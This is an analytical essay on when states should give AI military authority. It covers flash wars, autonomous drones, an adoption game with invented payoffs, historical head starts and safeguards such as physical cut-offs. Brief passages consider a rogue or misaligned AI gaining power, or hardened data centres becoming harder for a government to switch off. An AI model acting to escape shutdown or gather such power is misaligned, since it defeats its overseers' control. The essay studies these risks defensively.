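Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond and they have to hand control entirely to machines. Machines already have this kind of control, but only in the last-moment defence of ships and bases against missiles. Scharre expects its use to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front. People might still change the drones' general instructions, but they could not intervene in a particular attack.

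Scharre's other idea, a "flash war", is named after flash crashes, which are sudden falls in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the main US share index down by about 9%, and the index regained most of the loss the same afternoon. Scharre fears that military systems could react to one another so fast that a conflict would escalate before anyone could control it.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any system malfunctioning. Two hostile states each program their border defences to answer approaching drones with twice as many of their own, and each answer takes ten seconds. A single drone then strays across the border. After ten answers, the latest wave contains:

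2¹⁰ = 1,024 drones, 100 seconds after the first one strayed

Each state's rule looks reasonable by itself, and each system acts only in defense. Lacey's distinction between starting a war and responding to an attack would not help here, because the machines would determine whether an attack had begun.

Stock exchanges now halt trading for every trader when prices move too violently. Scharre points out that nobody can impose such a halt in a war, but a state can limit its own system. If either side's defences had to ask a person before sending more than 16 drones, the drone exchange would pause after four or five responses. The state with the limit would then face twice as many drones as it had sent, which would be a serious disadvantage if the attack was real and a minor one if it was not.

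Both of Scharre's ideas therefore support both haste and restraint. A state that expects combat to outpace people has reason to learn how to fight that way before its rivals do. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made worse decisions faster. But if both sides hurry, they may end up in a war that neither can stop. Scharre wants people to keep control and thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic. His estimate of several decades leaves much more time to wait and learn than Lacey's date of 2030 does.

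### Jamming, experience and soldiers' lives

An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes the drone useless if it cannot act alone. This is the strongest operational case for autonomy, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Mistakes are also most dangerous when the link is jammed, since nobody can call the drone back. Armed forces have some options short of full autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, though the cable limits their range. Other drones finish an attack on a target that the pilot has already marked. These methods work for many attacks on known targets, but not for drones that must search for targets far behind a jammed front. A late adopter would have to give up some of those missions, or use missiles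 instead where the targets are fixed.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt urgent defence against missiles. A legal minimum would at least stop developers from designing weapons that leave people no time to decide. But participants in the aircraft-recognition experiments had more than five seconds, and unreliable advice still swayed many of them. The rule also cannot protect anyone when jamming has cut off the person who is supposed to decide.

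Experience is harder to replace, and a force that has never used autonomous weapons might use them badly even if it buys good ones. Scharre argues that finding the best way to use a technology matters most in a military revolution, rather than having it first, and that armed forces never really know what works until they fight. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the American plan as a bet on learning faster than China and replacing whatever fails.

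Trials can teach some of the same lessons at less risk. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous system and its sensors did not detect them. Late adopters can also study other countries' wars, although they will see the results more clearly than the training and repairs behind them.

Early experience also brings accidents, which offset some of a technology's benefits. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries which adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake early adopters. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson's argument concerns national competition over many years, and he supports it with hypothetical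 scenarios rather than measurements. It fits a long rivalry well but a surprise attack poorly, because a country that loses the first month of a war may not have time to catch up.

If a machine can do a dangerous job, a commander who sends a person instead may be responsible for a needless death. But many dangerous jobs, such as carrying ammunition, clearing mines and bringing back the wounded, require no authority to kill, and a late adopter could still use machines for them. For jobs that do require it, commanders would have to compare the soldiers an autonomous weapon would save with the civilians and friendly troops it would hit by mistake. If a force refused to make that comparison even after years of good results, the refusal would be hard to defend to its own soldiers.

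### Does stopping an AI require another AI?

Waiting to adopt AI could be self-defeating if people needed it to defend themselves against a rogue system. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises prioritised rapid AI and cyber analysis. Hugging Face relied on a language model to analyse the July attack.

This is a good reason to adopt defensive tools early, but those tools need much less authority than a weapon. A model running on separate machines can read network records and advise investigators without being able to change anything. If an attack moves too fast for people, automatic circuit breakers like those Gruetzemacher recommends could isolate the affected computers until staff reconnected them. An AI that hunts other AI systems across networks would need far more power, and late adopters would have much better reason to refuse it.

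### The adoption game

Whether a state should wait depends partly on what its rival does. A simple game with invented payoffs shows how. Two states each choose whether to give AI military authority early or late. If both wait, each gets 3. If both adopt early, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both are less secure. A state that adopts early alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Early adopters also have accidents, which cost each of them an amount *c*:

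| | B waits | B adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 3; B 3 | A 0; B 4 − *c* |
| A adopts early | A 4 − *c*; B 0 | A 2 − *c*; B 2 − *c* |

If B waits, A does better by adopting early only when 4 − *c* is more than 3, so *c* must be below 1. If B adopts early, A does better by doing the same when 2 − *c* is more than 0, so *c* must be below 2. The game therefore changes with the cost of accidents:

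- Below 1, early adoption is better whatever the rival does. With *c* at 0.5, both states adopt early and get 1.5 each, although both would have had 3 if they had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 1 and 2, each state does best to match the other. Both can safely wait if each trusts the other to wait, but fear alone can make both hurry.
- Above 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

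In the middle range, a state has to estimate how likely its rival is to adopt early. If that probability is *p*, early adoption gives 4 − *c* − 2*p* on average and waiting gives 3 − 3*p*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below *c* − 1. With *c* at 1.2, a 20% chance that the rival will adopt early is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. With *c* at 1.8, it takes an 80% chance. Officials can therefore cause a race by exaggerating a rival's progress or by playing down the danger of accidents.

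#### When accidents harm the other side

Suppose that each early adopter's accidents also reduce its rival's payoff by 1. Both states' choices stay the same, because a state suffers from its rival's accidents whether or not it adopts early itself. With *c* at 0.5, both still adopt early, and each now gets 0.5 instead of 1.5. Both would gain more than before from an agreement to wait, but neither has any more reason to wait alone. A state would have more reason to wait if it had to compensate others for the damage it caused abroad or faced retaliation for it, because either would raise its own *c*.

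A flash war is different because it can happen only if both sides have fast systems. Suppose that it lowers each state's payoff by 2, but only if both have adopted early, and that *c* is still 0.5. Two early adopters then get −0.5 each. A state does better to wait and get 0 if its rival has already adopted early, but to adopt early and get 3.5 if its rival waits. Each would like to be the only early adopter, so each may try to commit first so that the other backs down. If both commit, they get the worst result in the game.

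RAND has used similar games to study the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, in studies such as *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the adoption game, such risks would make a state more cautious only if its own haste increased the danger to itself. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the usual label, and the middle range above shows how a race could look like that dilemma without being one.

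Real states also choose more than once. With *c* at 0.5, a state that breaks an agreement to wait gets 3.5 instead of 3 in the first year, a gain of 0.5. If its rival then adopts early too, the state loses 1.5 in every later year. So cheating leaves the state worse off, provided the rival notices and the cheat cannot win outright before the rival reacts. States would therefore need to be able to check on each other and to know how much of an advantage a head start gives.

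### What has a head start been worth?

Austria suffered heavily in 1866 because it had delayed adopting breech-loading rifles. Prussia had adopted one, the needle gun, 25 years earlier. Prussian soldiers could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as Austrians, who had to stand to load their rifles through the muzzle. Austrian commanders had seen the gun in action two years before, when they fought beside Prussia against Denmark. At Königgrätz that July, Austria and its Saxon ally lost about 44,000 men, including prisoners, while Prussia lost about 9,000. The war ended within weeks, before Austria could re-equip its infantry.

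Four years later France had a better rifle than Prussia's and an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, but it still lost. The French had kept the mitrailleuse so secret that few soldiers had trained with it, and they mostly used it at long range like a cannon. The early lead in tanks did not last either. Britain first used them in 1916, and the Treaty of Versailles then forbade Germany to have any. By 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them with thicker armour, but Germany had fitted its tanks with radios and concentrated them, and it won in six weeks.

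The US Army reorganised too early in the 1950s. Its planners expected small nuclear weapons to dominate the next war, so they replaced the regiments in each division with five "battle groups" that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. According to Plummer, these "Pentomic" groups proved too small for prolonged fighting, and the reorganisation left the Army less ready for real missions for nearly a decade. He describes a similar mistake in the 2000s, when the Army redesigned its forces around Future Combat Systems, a programme of automated and unmanned equipment. The technology did not mature, and the Army lost tens of billions of dollars before the programme ended.

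These two failures are better evidence against reorganising an army around AI than against using it. Plummer wants the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively wherever the technology is ready. He is a vice president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so his support for caution and ARI's are not independent. The Army was also lucky that no major enemy attacked during the Pentomic years, whereas Austria was weak and had to fight a war almost at once.

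In his 2010 book on how military innovations spread, Michael Horowitz argued that a state's capacity to adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Software is easy to copy, so a lead in AI models may be short, especially if rivals can download or steal them. Reorganising a force takes much longer, and a late adopter must still do it for itself. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that a state should prepare early even if it grants AI authority late. Plummer likewise wants Congress to replace the Pentagon's oldest computer systems before armed forces depend on AI that those systems cannot safely run.

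A handful of wars suggest that a head start matters most when war comes soon, the weapon already works and the rival cannot copy it in time, but they are too few to show how often early adopters win. Missile defence might meet those conditions. No one has yet shown that a general AI model for planning whole campaigns works.

### What late adoption could consist of

A force could use AI widely and still be slow to give it authority. Plummer would start with intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. He would keep any AI out of a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, until an independent team had tried to break the AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave related early advice, urging armed forces to avoid machine learning that an enemy could feed with false inputs until researchers understood such attacks better (EFF,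 2018). Adopting AI in this order would mean slower targeting and fewer attacks when signals are jammed. Rivals would find it very hard to check whether a force was following this order, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. Intelligence and supply work can give a misaligned AI considerable power, so even these early uses would need limits.

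Manual fallbacks would let units keep operating if they had to switch off their AI, but only if people practise them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. A brigade could similarly spend a week each year planning, communicating and moving supplies without its AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) makes a similar recommendation, advising the US military to use AI in ways that support cyber resilience and mission command, in which junior commanders receive an aim and decide for themselves how to achieve it. Maintaining manual fallbacks would take training time and mean paying staff whom AI might otherwise replace. Rivals could send observers to the exercises, as European states have long done with large manoeuvres, though they would learn little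 about what the force would do in a war.

Using different models for different functions would reduce correlated failure. Forethought and the LessWrong post "War Claude" both propose versions of this. Some units would have to use a weaker model, and engineers would have to make several systems work together. The Department of War's strategy might unintentionally make it easier to mix suppliers. For the sake of speed, it requires modular designs that let the department replace one company's component with another's. Rivals could hardly verify the mix of models, and no force would want to tell an enemy which model ran its air defences.

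A physical cut-off is a switch that cuts power to a weapon's firing mechanism or radio without relying on any software the AI could alter. Gruetzemacher suggests comparable controls for power plants and robots. However, an enemy who reached the switch, or learned to trigger it from a distance, could disarm the weapon. Inspectors could check a switch more easily than software, which makes cut-offs the best candidates for an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to tell a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical. They note that no comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in AI. Inspecting a switch would prove that the weapon had one that day, but not that soldiers would use it.

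Armed forces also need to learn from failures they keep secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposes that armed forces document every use of AI in a military operation and let auditors examine the records. Reviewers with security clearance would have to be able to inspect the decision processes of models with access to classified operations. This would take up scarce experts' time, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak. Commanders might also hesitate to report mistakes that could end their careers, so the rules would have to protect people who reported honestly. A rival could not confirm that the reports were complete, but it might receive a summary of a serious failure through the US-China incident channel, if that channel comes into use.

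Keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons is probably the measure that disadvantages a state least, and the United States and China have endorsed it. It would slow a state's response by a few minutes in a crisis, but the delay matters less if the state has submarines and other forces that would survive a first strike. Scharre gives a good reason to extend the restriction to AI that estimates whether an attack is coming. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they filled it with worthless data. A modern system would still lack real examples of a surprise nuclear attack to learn from, and nobody could measure how accurate its warnings were. Rivals cannot verify a promise to keep AI out of these decisions, but each has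 a strong interest in honoring it.

Most of these measures would benefit a state even if its rivals did nothing. Rehearsed fallbacks, varied models and working cut-offs make a force harder for a rogue AI or an enemy's hackers to disable. Only the delay in granting lethal authority leaves a state clearly worse off if its rival hurries, and that delay is also among the hardest measures to verify. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness. For example, states could announce tests of autonomous weapons in advance. In the middle range of the adoption game, such steps could lower a state's estimate of *p* enough to make waiting the better choice, though they would not prove that its rival was waiting.

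### Resilience without slowing down

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an alternative that does not require anyone to wait. It rejects both an all-out race to AGI and any restriction on the pace of AI development. Instead, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable once each side could survive an attack and still retaliate. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible.

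In the adoption game, the strategy would raise the payoff of 0 that a late adopter gets when its rival adopts early. If resilience raised that payoff to 1.5, a state would have reason to match an early rival only if *c* was below 0.5, instead of below 2. Resilience could also reduce the rival's payoff of 4, because the rival would gain less by attacking a country that could withstand the attack. Rideout might therefore make late adoption safer, although Frelinger and Mueller do not propose it for that purpose. It also does not require verifying what rivals are doing, because a state can strengthen its own power grid and communications without anyone's agreement.

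The strategy protects less against accidents at home, because a country could follow it and still give AI authority over its weapons within 30 days of a model's release. Resilience might even help a rogue AI. Protected power supplies and backup sites would keep a data centre running through an enemy's attack, but they would also make the data centre harder for the country's own government to switch off. Planners could reduce this risk by protecting hospitals, the grid and military communications first, and by giving every hardened data centre a physical cut-off that its own AI could not reach.
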